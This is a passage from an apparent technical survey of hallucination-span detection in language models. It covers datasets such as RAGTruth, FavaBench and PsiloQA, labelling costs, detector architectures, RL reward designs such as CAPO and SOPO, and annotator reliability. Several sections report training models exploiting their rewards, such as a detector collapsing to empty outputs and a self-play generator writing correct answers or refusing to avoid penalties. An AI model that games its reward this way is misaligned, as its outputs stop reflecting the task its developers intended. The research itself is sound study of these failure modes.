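| FavaBench | ChatGPT and Llama-2-chat, in ordinary answers | Students | 902 passages |
| FAVA training data | ChatGPT and GPT-4, on instruction | The same models, as they insert it | 35,074 |
| PsiloQA | 24 models answering without the passage | GPT-4o | About 70,000 |
| TokenHD | GPT-4o-mini, in ordinary solutions | Four models; GPT-5 and o3 for the test set | About 49,000 |
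| Code and tool-output benchmark | Gemma 4 or Qwen 3.6, on instruction | The program that applies the edit; the code test set also had a review | 74,285 |
| HAD | GPT-4o, on instruction | GPT-4o; Xu and colleagues for the test set | About 90,000 |

### What the labels cost

Mishra and colleagues paid $3.50 for each annotation of a FavaBench response, which took about ten minutes. Generating FAVA's training data cost about $3,000 in ChatGPT and GPT-4 fees, or less than nine cents per example. Having people annotate the same number of passages once each, at the FavaBench rate, would have cost about $123,000. The budget limited the size of the dataset, although FAVA was still improving with more data at 30,000 examples.

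PsiloQA was cheaper still. Rykov and colleagues estimate that labelling it with GPT-4o cost $535, less than a cent per answer, and that labelling RAGTruth's question-answering portion cost roughly $3,000, or about 50 cents per answer. The RAGTruth estimate is probably too low. At RAGTruth's wage of $25 an hour, $3,000 pays for 120 hours of work. With two annotators for each of the 5,934 answers, each annotator would have had about 36 seconds per answer, hardly enough to read three web passages and check a response against them.

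These prices cover different work. FavaBench's annotators had to search the web for evidence, whereas GPT-4o was given the relevant passage and a reference answer when it labelled PsiloQA. FAVA's $3,000 covered writing the passages and the errors as well as labelling them. Still, human labelling costs so much more than machine labelling that a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a few thousand human labels and a far larger number of machine ones.

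### Do inserted errors prepare a detector for natural ones?

The usual objection to inserted errors is that a detector may learn to spot the insertion. Min and colleagues use natural errors in TokenHD, arguing that synthetic errors follow a limited set of patterns that may not match the errors models make in practice.

Good evidence for the objection predates the chatbot era. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained detectors on two kinds of synthetic error: edits made by rules that swapped names, numbers and pronouns or added a "not", and low-ranked outputs from a paraphrasing model. The detectors scored over 90% on new synthetic examples. They scored between 64% and 77% on real errors in summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles, and between 51% and 54% on the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, where guessing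 would give 50%. A detector trained on just 2,000 of the human-annotated BBC summaries reached 78.7%.

But the same detector scored at most 55.9% on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, far worse than the best detector trained on rule-made errors. The summarizers had made different mistakes: most errors in the BBC summaries were additions from outside the article, while those in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries mostly misrepresented what the article said. To produce a useful detector, even natural training errors therefore have to resemble the errors it will encounter, and inserted errors can sometimes resemble them more closely than natural errors from another task.

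Language models can write more varied errors than Goyal and Durrett's rules could. FAVA was trained only on inserted errors, yet it beat prompted ChatGPT and GPT-4 at finding the natural ones in FavaBench, although GPT-4 was not given retrieved documents. HAD's results are more mixed. Xu and colleagues compared their 14-billion-parameter detector with GPT-4o on the four parts of HaluEval, a benchmark consisting largely of hallucinations generated on request. HAD was ahead on dialogue (82% to 74%) and summarization (81% to 71%) and level on question answering. It was slightly behind (80% to 81%) on the remaining part, which contains ordinary model responses to general instructions. That part also covers a wider range of tasks, so the natural errors may not be the only reason HAD lost its lead. On FaithBench, a set of summaries by modern models, HAD scored 52%, close to chance, but GPT-4o scored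 only 56%.

Kovács and colleagues' results suggest that inserted errors are often easier to find. They trained one detector on their own data together with RAGTruth and PsiloQA, so its training covered every kind of error in the tests. Its span-F1 was 0.82 on inserted errors in answers about Wikipedia pages, 0.73 on PsiloQA and 0.57 on RAGTruth. Some of the gap comes from span boundaries, which are exact for inserted errors while human annotators place them differently. But the detector was also worse at deciding whether a RAGTruth answer contained any error at all, with an F1 of 0.82, against 0.97 for the Wikipedia answers. Inserted errors were harder to find in code, where the evidence is long and the wrong detail can be tiny, and span-F1 was only 0.60.

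*HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, tests whether a detector trained only on inserted errors transfers to genuine reviews. On 1,161 genuine reviews in which people had found 20 hallucinations, the detector caught all 20 but also raised roughly 250 false alarms, a rate of 22.1%. An editor who wanted to double-check suspicious reviews might accept that rate. The detector would make a poor reward, though, because more than nine in ten of its penalties would fall on reviews with no hallucinations.

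The share of penalties that fall on clean answers depends on how common errors are. If 43% of a policy's answers contained a hallucination, as in RAGTruth, that share would be only about 23% at the same detection rates. But successful training makes errors rarer, so the share would grow. A developer who trains a detector on inserted errors should therefore measure its false alarms on the policy's own correct answers, and again as the policy improves.

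## Experiments that train detectors to mark spans

A detector can mark hallucinations either by writing out the hallucinated words or by classifying every token of the response. Niu and colleagues trained a generative detector, which reads the source and the response and lists the hallucinated phrases. A program then searches the response for each phrase to find where it starts and ends. FAVA is also generative, but it writes out the whole passage with its corrections.

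The alternative is a token classifier built on an encoder, a language model that represents each token in the context of the others but does not generate text. A small extra layer turns each representation into a probability that the token is hallucinated. Adjacent tokens with probabilities above a cut-off, usually 0.5, form a span.

A token classifier is fast because it processes the whole text in one pass, and its marks always have exact positions. Developers can also raise its cut-off to reduce false alarms. A generative detector is slower, and if it misquotes a phrase, the program can't locate that phrase in the text. Such misquotes are frequent in the model-written labels in TokenHD. But a generative detector can reason in writing before it answers, and developers can build it from a strong general-purpose model.

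Kovács and colleagues compared their own detector, a generative model with 2 billion parameters, with an encoder on their code examples. The generative detector had a span-F1 of 60.2 out of 100, and the encoder had 50.8. Their precision was about the same (59.6% and 61.9%), but the generative detector found 60.9% of the hallucinated characters, while the encoder found only 43.0%. The generative design probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since a larger generative model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, had a span-F1 of only 50.7.

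### The 2024 baselines

Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B for one pass over the RAGTruth training data and compared it with two OpenAI models that they only prompted. On the 2,700 test responses, the fine-tuned model had a span-F1 of 52.7, GPT-4-turbo had 28.3 and GPT-3.5-turbo had 12.8.

GPT-4-turbo found 60.9% of the hallucinated text, compared with 50.2% for the fine-tuned model. But according to the annotators, only 18.4% of the characters GPT-4-turbo marked were hallucinated, compared with 55.6% for the fine-tuned model. If a developer had used GPT-4-turbo's marks as penalties, most of them would have fallen on acceptable text. The gap was smaller when the detectors only had to decide whether a response contained any hallucination, with an F1 score of 78.7 for the fine-tuned model and 63.4 for GPT-4-turbo. The fine-tuned model was weakest on news summaries, where it found only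 30.8% of the hallucinated characters.

FAVA's results on FavaBench use a different measure. Mishra and colleagues considered span boundaries too subjective to score automatically, so they checked whether a detector correctly reported that a sentence contained an error of a given type. They averaged the F1 scores for the six types. FAVA, built on Llama-2-chat 7B, scored 48.1 on one model's responses and 47.2 on another's, while GPT-4 scored 34.2 and 42.5.

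FAVA had an advantage in this comparison because it received five retrieved Wikipedia documents with each response. GPT-4 received none because of the cost. Mishra and colleagues tested ChatGPT with and without retrieval, and retrieval raised its averages by 5.6 and 3.7 points. A similar improvement would have brought GPT-4 almost level with FAVA on the second set of responses but left it well behind on the first.

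The averages are a little puzzling because they aren't the plain means of the six scores in the same table. The plain means would be 44.8 and 41.1 for FAVA and 27.1 and 29.9 for GPT-4, which would make FAVA's lead larger. FAVA also leads on the simpler task of detecting whether a sentence contains any error, with F1 scores of 79.6 and 80.3, against 60.8 and 74.2 for GPT-4.

All of these models are now well out of date, but the results showed that a small model trained on span labels could beat a much larger one that was only prompted. Researchers using RAGTruth have since mostly tried to beat other trained detectors.

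### Smaller detectors

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trained a token classifier on RAGTruth. The classifier beat the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B at about a thirtieth of its size. It uses ModernBERT, an encoder that accepts up to 8,192 tokens. The original BERT accepted only 512, but RAGTruth examples average about 800 tokens and can exceed 2,600. The classifier takes the source, question and answer together as input, but only its predictions on the answer tokens count toward the training loss.

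LettuceDetect had a span-F1 of 58.9 with 396 million parameters and 55.4 with 150 million. Kovács and Recski report that it processes 30 to 60 examples per second on a single graphics processor. Speed matters for a reward because reinforcement learning may require checking hundreds of thousands of sampled answers. Like the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, LettuceDetect did poorly on summaries, where it found only 35.5% of the hallucinated characters.

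LettuceDetect outperforms Llama-2-13B when scored by character, but not when scored by sentence on RAGTruth material in *SHAM-Bench* (2026). *SHAM-Bench*, a benchmark that combines several span-labelled datasets, reports sentence-level F1 scores for Llama-2-13B of 0.75 on business overviews and 0.85 on summaries, compared with 0.72 and 0.71 for LettuceDetect. A developer who plans to reward whole sentences might therefore choose a different detector from one who plans to reward tokens.

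Miyu Yamada and Yuki Arase used the same encoder in another way in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*. Their idea is that a reader who has the source could usually guess a missing word in a faithful answer, but not a missing word that the model made up. The detector works as follows:

1. It hides one token of the answer and reads the rest together with the source.
2. It compares its representation of the gap with its representation of every token in the source, and takes the closest match.
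3. If even the closest match is poor, it marks the hidden token as hallucinated.
4. It repeats this for every token in the answer.

Training lowers the match scores of hallucinated spans and raises those of faithful spans. The closest match also shows the user where to look in the source. In one RAGTruth answer, a model wrote that a disability law applies to employers with "twenty" or more employees. The detector marked "twenty" and pointed to "four" in the source's phrase "four to fifteen employees".

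The method detects additions much better than contradictions, catching 75.8% of the characters in evident baseless information but only 15.8% of those in evident conflicts. A contradiction usually sits among words that closely resemble the source, so the hidden word seems easy to match. In one case, a pharmacists' association opposed certain laws according to the source but had urged them according to the answer, and the detector matched "urged" to "oppose" with high confidence. A policy trained against this detector would learn to stop adding material but would rarely be penalized for contradicting the source.

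On question answering, the method found 82.7% of the hallucinated characters, compared with LettuceDetect's 62.1%, but its lower precision gave it a lower span-F1 (54.8 versus 64.4). Its span-F1 was also lower on summaries (40.3 versus 44.6). It was trained on less data than LettuceDetect, since Yamada and Arase left out the business overviews. They also note that it is slow on long answers, because the encoder must rerun for every token.

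### Rewarding the right span

Su and colleagues tested whether a detector would do better if it reasoned first. They began with two models that had not been trained for the task, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and asked each to find the hallucinated spans in RAGTruth responses, either directly or after writing out its reasoning. With one attempt per response, reasoning made no difference to Qwen2.5-7B and helped Qwen3-8B only a little.

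They then let each model make K attempts and kept the one with the highest span-F1. The reasoning versions' lead grew as K increased. This shows that the models could already produce good answers some of the time, and reinforcement learning can make such answers more frequent. The procedure itself can't be used as a detector, because choosing the best attempt requires the correct labels.

RL4HS uses GRPO with groups of 16 attempts and span-F1 as the reward. When a response has no hallucinations, the detector scores 1 for returning an empty list and 0 for any other list.

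A detector can easily earn a full reward on a clean response by returning an empty list. When the response contains a hallucination, the detector has to find the right words, and it may still score poorly because span-F1 is so sensitive to boundaries. Su and colleagues found that, under GRPO, empty lists received higher advantages on average than lists with spans. As training went on, precision stayed high but recall fell.

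The obvious remedy is a smaller reward for a correct empty list, but GRPO's standardization cancels it. Suppose the detector makes eight attempts at a clean response. Six return an empty list and score 1, and two mark something and score 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are

empty list: (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58

something marked: (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73

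Now halve the reward for a correct empty list, from 1 to 0.5. The mean falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.217:

empty list: (0.5 − 0.375) / 0.217 = +0.58

something marked: (0 − 0.375) / 0.217 = −1.73

Multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number doesn't change the value of the fraction, because it multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by that number too.

Su and colleagues therefore apply the discount after the standardization. Their version, Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), multiplies the advantages by 0.5 whenever the response is free of hallucinations. They chose 0.5 by testing on validation data. To see the effect, add a second group of eight attempts, this time at a response that does contain a hallucination. Five attempts return an empty list, two mark the wrong words, and one overlaps with the labelled span and scores 0.5:

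| Response | Detector's output | Attempts | Reward | GRPO advantage | CAPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Empty list | 6 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.29 |
| Clean | Something marked | 2 | 0 | −1.73 | −0.87 |
| Hallucinated | Empty list | 5 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Hallucinated | Wrong words marked | 2 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Hallucinated | Partly right span | 1 | 0.5 | +2.65 | +2.65 |

Under GRPO, the eleven empty lists have an average advantage of +0.14, although five of them are wrong, and the five attempts that mark something average −0.31, so the detector learns to return empty lists. Under CAPO, the averages are −0.01 and +0.03, so training favors neither behavior by much. The averages are this close only because of the numbers in the example, but the discount always shifts the balance toward marking spans.

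### What the span reward gained

Su and colleagues trained detectors from Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They compared them with supervised detectors, which learned to reproduce the annotators' lists without reasoning, and with two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025 that had no training on RAGTruth. The scores are averages over the three tasks:

| Detector | Span-F1 | Precision | Recall |
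|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 42.2 | 30.0 | 71.2 |
| o3, prompted | 51.2 | 43.2 | 63.0 |
| Supervised, 7B | 50.1 | 54.1 | 47.0 |
| GRPO, 7B | 54.2 | 64.9 | 47.3 |
| CAPO, 7B | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |
| Supervised, 14B | 55.4 | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| CAPO, 14B | 58.3 | 61.3 | 56.1 |

Reinforcement learning itself accounted for most of the 7B detector's improvement over supervised training, adding 4.1 points. CAPO added another 1.7 by increasing recall at a small loss of precision. The advantage over supervised training shrank from 5.8 points at 7B to 2.9 at 14B, and on question answering the 14B detector was less than a point ahead of its supervised counterpart.

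GPT-5's low score doesn't necessarily mean it was bad at finding errors. In the prompts they list, Su and colleagues ask only whether a text contains hallucinations. They don't explain RAGTruth's conventions, such as treating an empty field in a restaurant's record as unknown, which the trained detectors could learn from thousands of examples. GPT-5 found more of the labelled text than any other detector in the table, but it also marked a lot of unlabelled text. Other annotators might have marked some of that text too.

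Su and colleagues also tried removing the division by the standard deviation, following a variant of GRPO called Dr.GRPO. A smaller reward for a correct empty list, which they call γ, then does have an effect:

| γ | Span-F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 52.3 |
| 0.5 | 54.7 | 62.2 | 49.4 |
| 1.0 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 45.8 |

A larger γ makes the detector more cautious, so precision rises and recall falls. Su and colleagues describe the opposite effect, but their figures fit their explanation of the original problem. The best of the three settings did slightly better than ordinary GRPO but did not match CAPO's 55.9, so adjusting the reward helps, but less than CAPO does.

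Whether the detector learned to reason well is less certain. Su and colleagues give the example of a restaurant overview that mentions "catering services", which the restaurant's record does not list. The untrained model accepted the claim, and RL4HS marked it. Su and colleagues regard RL4HS's reasoning as a systematic check of the claim against the record, but the reasoning is muddled. It calls the phrase "inconsistent", suggests it may be a typing error, and never clearly states that the record does not list catering services. The reward depends only on the final list, so the training does not require sound reasoning.

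Su and colleagues also report that a detector trained on two of the tasks still outperformed several untrained reasoning models on the third.

*HARPO* (2026) tests more directly whether the span reward matters. It compares two versions of a detector, one whose reward includes the spans and one rewarded only for the yes-or-no verdict on the whole response. The span reward raised span-F1 from 44.4 to 50.4. But a supervised detector still did better on question answering, with 61.3 against 53.6, so reinforcement learning with a span reward doesn't reliably beat supervised training on the annotations.

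### Hints from a teacher

On a hard example, every attempt may miss the span and score zero, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the detector try again after a hint.

The detector, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, reasons and then lists spans. If the list's span-F1 is below 0.6, a larger teacher model intervenes with a probability of 60%. The teacher has the correct answer but must not reveal it. It explains which step of the reasoning went wrong and asks a leading question, and the detector tries again. The detector can make up to six attempts. The cut-off is deliberately low so that the detector does not learn to copy mistakes in the annotators' labels.

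The reward is the average span-F1 over all attempts. If only the last attempt counted, the detector could submit an empty list first to get a hint. Dong and colleagues also deduct 20% for each extra attempt. A detector that scores 0.4 and then 0.8 averages 0.6, which the deduction lowers to 0.48, while one that scores 0.6 in a single attempt keeps 0.6. The deduction comes before standardization and doesn't cancel, because it varies within the group. In testing, the detector has one attempt and no teacher.

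SOPO reached a span-F1 of 63.3 on RAGTruth. Dong and colleagues trained other detectors from the same starting point, which gives a cleaner comparison than scores from separate papers:

| Training of the 4B detector | Span-F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 58.7 | 57.5 | 59.9 |
| Then GRPO | 60.2 | 66.4 | 55.1 |
| Then CAPO | 60.4 | 62.2 | 58.7 |
| Then SOPO | 63.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 |

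Here CAPO raises recall by 3.6 points over GRPO, as Su and colleagues designed it to, but precision falls by about as much and span-F1 hardly changes. The 1.7-point gain in the original experiments may therefore depend on the starting model. Su and colleagues trained an ordinary chat model directly, while Dong and colleagues' detector already had supervised training on the task.

Dong and colleagues also argue that CAPO destroys a useful property of GRPO by scaling the advantages afterwards. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, which keeps the updates stable. Scaling does destroy this property if the factor differs between attempts in the same group, as it would with a deduction for extra attempts, but CAPO doesn't seem to. All the attempts in a group concern the same response, so CAPO halves all of their advantages if the response is clean and none if it isn't. This makes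 clean responses count for less in training, but the advantages still add up to zero, as the clean group's do in the example above, apart from rounding.

Removing the leading question from the hint lowered span-F1 to 59.5, no better than GRPO, while removing the explanation lowered it only to 62.3. When the teacher could reveal facts from the correct answer, the detector earned higher rewards early in training but scored 61.7 on the test. Dong and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the training data.

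The size of the gain is uncertain. SOPO was only 0.4 points ahead of GRPO with an 8B detector and 1.9 points ahead with a 1.7B detector. Dong and colleagues ran each 4B detector ten times on the test set and estimated SOPO's lead over GRPO at 3.85 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.6. But they selected those runs by span-F1 and didn't repeat the training, so the interval doesn't show how much the result would vary if they trained the detectors again.

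Dong and colleagues trained their supervised detector to reason. To create its training data, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write several reasoned answers for each of 5,090 examples and kept those with the highest span-F1. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then added only 1.5 points, compared with 4.1 in Su and colleagues' experiments, where the supervised 7B detector did not reason. Some of RL4HS's gain may therefore have come from reasoning rather than from the reward.

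Good reasoning for training a detector is hard to produce, though. In another experiment, SOPO's 80-billion-parameter teacher was given the correct spans for 10,000 examples and wrote explanations for them. Training the detector on these explanations lowered its average span-F1 from 58.7 to 50.1, possibly because explanations written by a model that already has the answer don't show how to find it.

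### A yes-or-no reward

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for more human labels by having one model write hallucinations while another learns to detect them. Both start from the same small model.

The generator reads a question and a document and writes an answer that is meant to contain a hallucination. The detector checks the answer ten times. If it catches the hallucination in three of the ten checks, the generator's reward is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it never does, the reward is zero, because the detector can't learn from an example that is too hard for it. The generator is then frozen, and the detector trains on its answers mixed with faithful ones, after which the cycle can repeat.

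The detector still lists spans, but its reward depends only on whether it correctly judges if the answer contains a hallucination. Yang and colleagues chose this because a small generator can't reliably write a hallucination and also mark exactly where it is. A span reward based on wrong positions would train the detector to mark the wrong words. The yes-or-no label is easier to get right because the generator was told to hallucinate.

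Even that label can be wrong. The easiest way for the generator to fool the detector is to write a correct answer, which the detector will usually be right to accept. Yang and colleagues therefore reward the generator only if its answer leaves out the known correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the document. The generator then learned to refuse or write something meaningless, so they added a penalty for that. With all the safeguards, nine of ten sampled answers contained a hallucination, compared with none of ten without the checks on the answer's content. The samples are tiny, but the difference is large.

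The simpler reward doesn't teach the detector where the error is. A detector that lists the entire answer as hallucinated gets the same reward as one that lists only the wrong date. Yang and colleagues report only response-level scores on RAGTruth, so their results can't show whether the spans became better or worse.

The method raised the average F1 over the three tasks. A 7B detector that reasons scored 70.1 after reinforcement learning on RAGTruth's own labels and 74.3 after three rounds of self-play. For a detector that doesn't reason, one round raised the average from 78.9 to 80.5. The detector without reasoning scored clearly higher, which complicates the case for reasoning. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because that detector learned directly from RAGTruth's human labels, while the reasoning one began with a small set of its own successful attempts.

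The generator also has to keep improving. Yang and colleagues tested this with a 4B model on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking datasets. When they kept the generator fixed and trained the detector for the same number of steps, the detector's score rose from 82.5 to 83.3 in the first round and then dropped to 73.6 in the second. Training the generator as well gave scores of 83.8 and 84.4.

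### The best score on RAGTruth

SOPO's 63.3 is the highest span-F1 reported on RAGTruth as of late 2026. Comparing it with earlier scores takes some care, because the studies combine the three tasks differently. Niu and colleagues, Kovács and Recski, and Dong and colleagues pool all the characters before computing span-F1, so the business overviews, which have most of the marked text, count most. Su and colleagues compute a score for each task and average the three. In the table below, the averages for the detectors other than RL4HS are calculated from their task scores, and the pooled scores for RL4HS are Dong and colleagues' estimates:

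| Detector | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | Average | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B | 58.2 | 53.5 | 38.8 | 50.2 | 52.7 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 64.4 | 60.0 | 44.6 | 56.4 | 58.9 |
| RL4HS, 7B | 56.4 | 60.4 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 56.9 |
| RL4HS, 14B | 54.8 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| SOPO, 4B | 63.9 | 66.0 | 55.7 | 61.9 | 63.3 |

SOPO leads on both measures. LettuceDetect is ahead of the larger RL4HS detector when the characters are pooled, but behind it on the average. LettuceDetect, by far the smallest detector, still has the highest score on question answering, and the 14B version of RL4HS has the highest on summaries.

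All five detectors were tested on the official RAGTruth split, except that Su and colleagues' question-answering set has 875 responses instead of 900. The 25 missing responses are too few to explain a gap of several points. Scoring is another small source of doubt, because Niu and colleagues did not publish their code for scoring spans and Kovács and Recski had to write their own.

With a span-F1 of 63.3, SOPO still disagrees with the annotators a lot, partly because of errors in the labels. The annotators did not mark about a third of the characters that SOPO marks, and SOPO misses about 40% of the characters they did mark. It is much better at deciding whether a response contains any hallucination, with an F1 of 84.8, but the supervised detector it started from already had 84.7. The extra training improved where the detector puts its marks, which matters if a developer wants to penalize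 individual tokens but makes little difference if the reward is one verdict per answer.

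## How reliable the span labels are

Errors in the labels do more than distort a detector's test score. A detector trained on them also learns to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

### What agreement between annotators measures

RAGTruth's two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained any hallucination. Part of that would happen by chance. If each had marked 43% of responses at random, they would have agreed on 51%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

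kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

(0.918 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.83

A kappa of 0.83 is high. The 78.8% agreement on spans is harder to interpret because Niu and colleagues do not say how much two spans had to overlap to count as a match.

FavaBench's agreement figures could be Cohen's kappa or raw agreement. Mishra and colleagues write that they calculated kappa, but they report percentages: 75.1% on whether a sentence contains an error and 60.3% on its exact type. A kappa of 0.75 would be good, but raw agreement of 75% might not be, because two annotators who each marked a fifth of sentences at random would agree on 68% of them.

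Wu and colleagues had two people mark errors in the same 300 examples from QA-Feedback, their dataset of answers to ambiguous factual questions. The two seldom chose exactly the same start and end for an error, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false or unverifiable statement, so Wu and colleagues score facts by the sentence. They also found more agreement on each kind of error than on which of two whole answers was better, so vague boundaries are not a reason to return to preference labels.

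*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measured annotators' accuracy as well as their agreement. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers based on documents that average 9,300 characters and run to 94,000. After two rounds of training, a single annotator labelled sentences correctly about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have been right about 92% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so they seem to have shared some mistakes. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two annotators, was only 0.46.

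The guidelines sometimes require annotators to make fine distinctions. In one example, an article mentions "Docter" defending a fifth *Toy Story* film, and the answer calls him Pixar's chief creative officer. Annotators should label that "not mentioned" because the article doesn't give his job. But if an article says that a company will "pick, pack, ship" products, annotators should accept an answer that calls this fulfillment logistics.

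Chen and colleagues collected up to six votes per sentence and removed the weakest annotators partway through. More votes help when annotators make different mistakes, but not when they all overlook the same error. Measures of agreement can't reveal such an error either, because the annotators who missed it all agree.

### Keeping the disagreement

Most datasets settle on one set of spans, but Mu-SHROOM kept the annotators' disagreements. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vazquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes this competition, in which 43 teams looked for hallucinated spans in answers in 14 languages. Each character has a soft label, the share of annotators who marked it as hallucinated, and a hard label, which is 1 only if more than half did.

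The organisers of the competition, which was part of the SemEval series on language processing, asked each system for a probability for every character and ranked the systems on two measures. One is the intersection-over-union between the system's prediction and the hard labels, the same overlap measure that Rykov and colleagues used to check PsiloQA's labels. The other is the correlation between the system's probabilities and the annotators' soft labels.

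Suppose an answer wrongly credits a director with "Russian Ark (2011)". All five annotators mark the 11-character title, and two also mark the bracketed year, which adds seven characters including the space before it. The title's soft label is 1.0 and the year's is 0.4, so only the title has a hard label. A system that marks both scores 11/18 = 0.61 on intersection-over-union. One that gives the title a probability of 1.0, the year 0.4 and everything else 0 correlates perfectly with the soft labels.

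*NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) reports a high-ranking system that averaged 0.531 on the first measure and 0.567 on the second. For a single answer, an intersection-over-union of 0.531 equals a span-F1 of 0.69.

Soft labels could be useful for rewards because a developer could penalize each token in proportion to the share of annotators who marked it. TokenHD's scores have a similar form but come from models. But a soft label of 0.4 can mean either that annotators doubted whether the text was wrong, or that they were sure of the error and disagreed about where it ended.

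### Relabelling RAGTruth

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-annotated 2,675 RAGTruth responses, nearly the whole test set. A language model judged each response first and disagreed with the original label on 1,546 of them (58%). Two of the paper's authors independently reviewed all of these cases and then discussed their differences, which left under 0.5% in dispute. They kept the other 1,129 labels after checking 70 at random and finding over 98% correct.

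The new version, RAGTruth-Enhance, has 3,540 added spans. Of the 1,546 changed responses, 676 had no marked span before. Yu and colleagues sort the additions into these patterns:

| Pattern | Added spans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 1,367 | 38.6% |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 900 | 25.4% |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.5% |
| Interference from the model's prior knowledge | 286 | 8.1% |
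| Other | 366 | 10.3% |

Some of the added labels mark clear errors. One source said an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew", which the original annotators did not mark. Other additions are more debatable. One source called a country the easiest place from which to enter another, the model called it a "common route", and the new labels count that as baseless. The numerical and prior-knowledge patterns, which are probably the easiest to verify, make up only a third of the additions. The rest may partly reflect a stricter standard.

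The process also calls for caution. Yu and colleagues give 1,546 as both the number of cases the model flagged and the number in which the labels changed. If both figures are right, the reviewers agreed with the model every time, which would be remarkable on a task that people find this hard. Yu and colleagues were also building a detector based on language models, which they then tested on the new labels.

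Chen and colleagues show how much model-generated labels can inflate a similar model's score. A model judge given three worked examples had an F1 of 69.2 against TRIVIA+'s human labels, but 92.9 against labels produced with the same prompt without the examples. Human review should make RAGTruth-Enhance much less biased than that, but a model still selected the cases that reviewers saw.

In a separate project, RAGTruth++, two annotators independently rechecked 408 question-answering and summarization responses, and the number of spans rose from 86 to 865. RAGTruth-Enhance has only about three times as many spans as the original, but it also includes the business overviews, where the original annotators had already marked far more. The size of the increase clearly depends on the reviewers' standard and how they divide text into spans. But both projects found many errors missing from the original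 labels, despite the 91.8% agreement.

### Are the false alarms real errors?

Large prompted models tend to flag almost every response that RAGTruth's annotators marked, along with many that they didn't. In *HARPO*, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a recall of 98.7% and a precision of 45.0% at the response level. It may have been finding errors that the annotators missed.

By the new labels, roughly 40% to 60% of DeepSeek's false alarms were probably real errors. The original labels mark 943 of the 2,700 test responses as hallucinated. DeepSeek's scores imply that it flagged about 2,070 responses, about 1,140 of them false alarms under those labels. The relabelling moved 676 responses from clean to hallucinated. If DeepSeek had flagged all 676, its precision would rise to about 78%. If it had flagged only about 65% of them, the same rate as for other responses originally labelled clean, its precision would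 be about 66%.

DeepSeek flagged about 880 of the 900 business overviews, so it would have flagged nearly any overview containing a missed error, whether or not it detected that error.

None of these studies scored DeepSeek on the relabelled data, but Yu and colleagues did score another large model, GLM-4.7, inside their own detector. RT4CHART splits an answer into claims, checks each claim against overlapping chunks of the source, and then checks it again against the whole source. One unsupported claim is enough to flag the answer. They report 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses as in the original labels, which comes to about 60% of the total. That figure makes it possible to estimate how many clean responses each detector flags:

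| Detector, on RAGTruth-Enhance | Precision | Recall | Clean responses flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 90.7% | 54.5% | 8% |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 92.0% | 39% |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 66.3% | 99.2% | 76% |
| Flagging every response | 60% | 100% | 100% |

GLM-4.7's precision is only about six percentage points higher than it would be if every response were flagged. So this large model still flagged most of the clean responses, even after reviewers had used a language model to find missing errors and had added them to the labels. Checking each claim separately probably contributes to these false flags. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 40% of clean answers that contain ten claims. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that RT4CHART can flag faithful answers when the source is repetitive,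 contradicts itself or has small inconsistencies in wording.

Chen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on RAGTruth's question-answering portion with two prompts. Their own prompt gave a precision of 48.2% and a recall of 85.6%. A version revised by an automatic prompt optimizer lowered precision to 37.3% and raised recall to 96.3%. The labels and the model were the same, so missing labels can't explain the second prompt's lower precision.

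The first prompt's precision was higher on TRIVIA+, where several people voted on each sentence, at 60.1%. But errors are about twice as common in TRIVIA+, which raises precision even if the judge is no more accurate. The judge flagged about 29% of clean answers there, compared with 20% on RAGTruth. TRIVIA+'s longer documents may account for some of that difference. Still, if missing labels had caused most of the false alarms on RAGTruth, TRIVIA+'s more careful labels should have reduced them.

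Low precision on the original RAGTruth labels therefore exaggerates how often large models raise false alarms, though they still raise many. A developer choosing between a trained detector and a prompted judge should have people review a sample of the disputed spans without telling them which came from the judge.

### What label errors do to a reward

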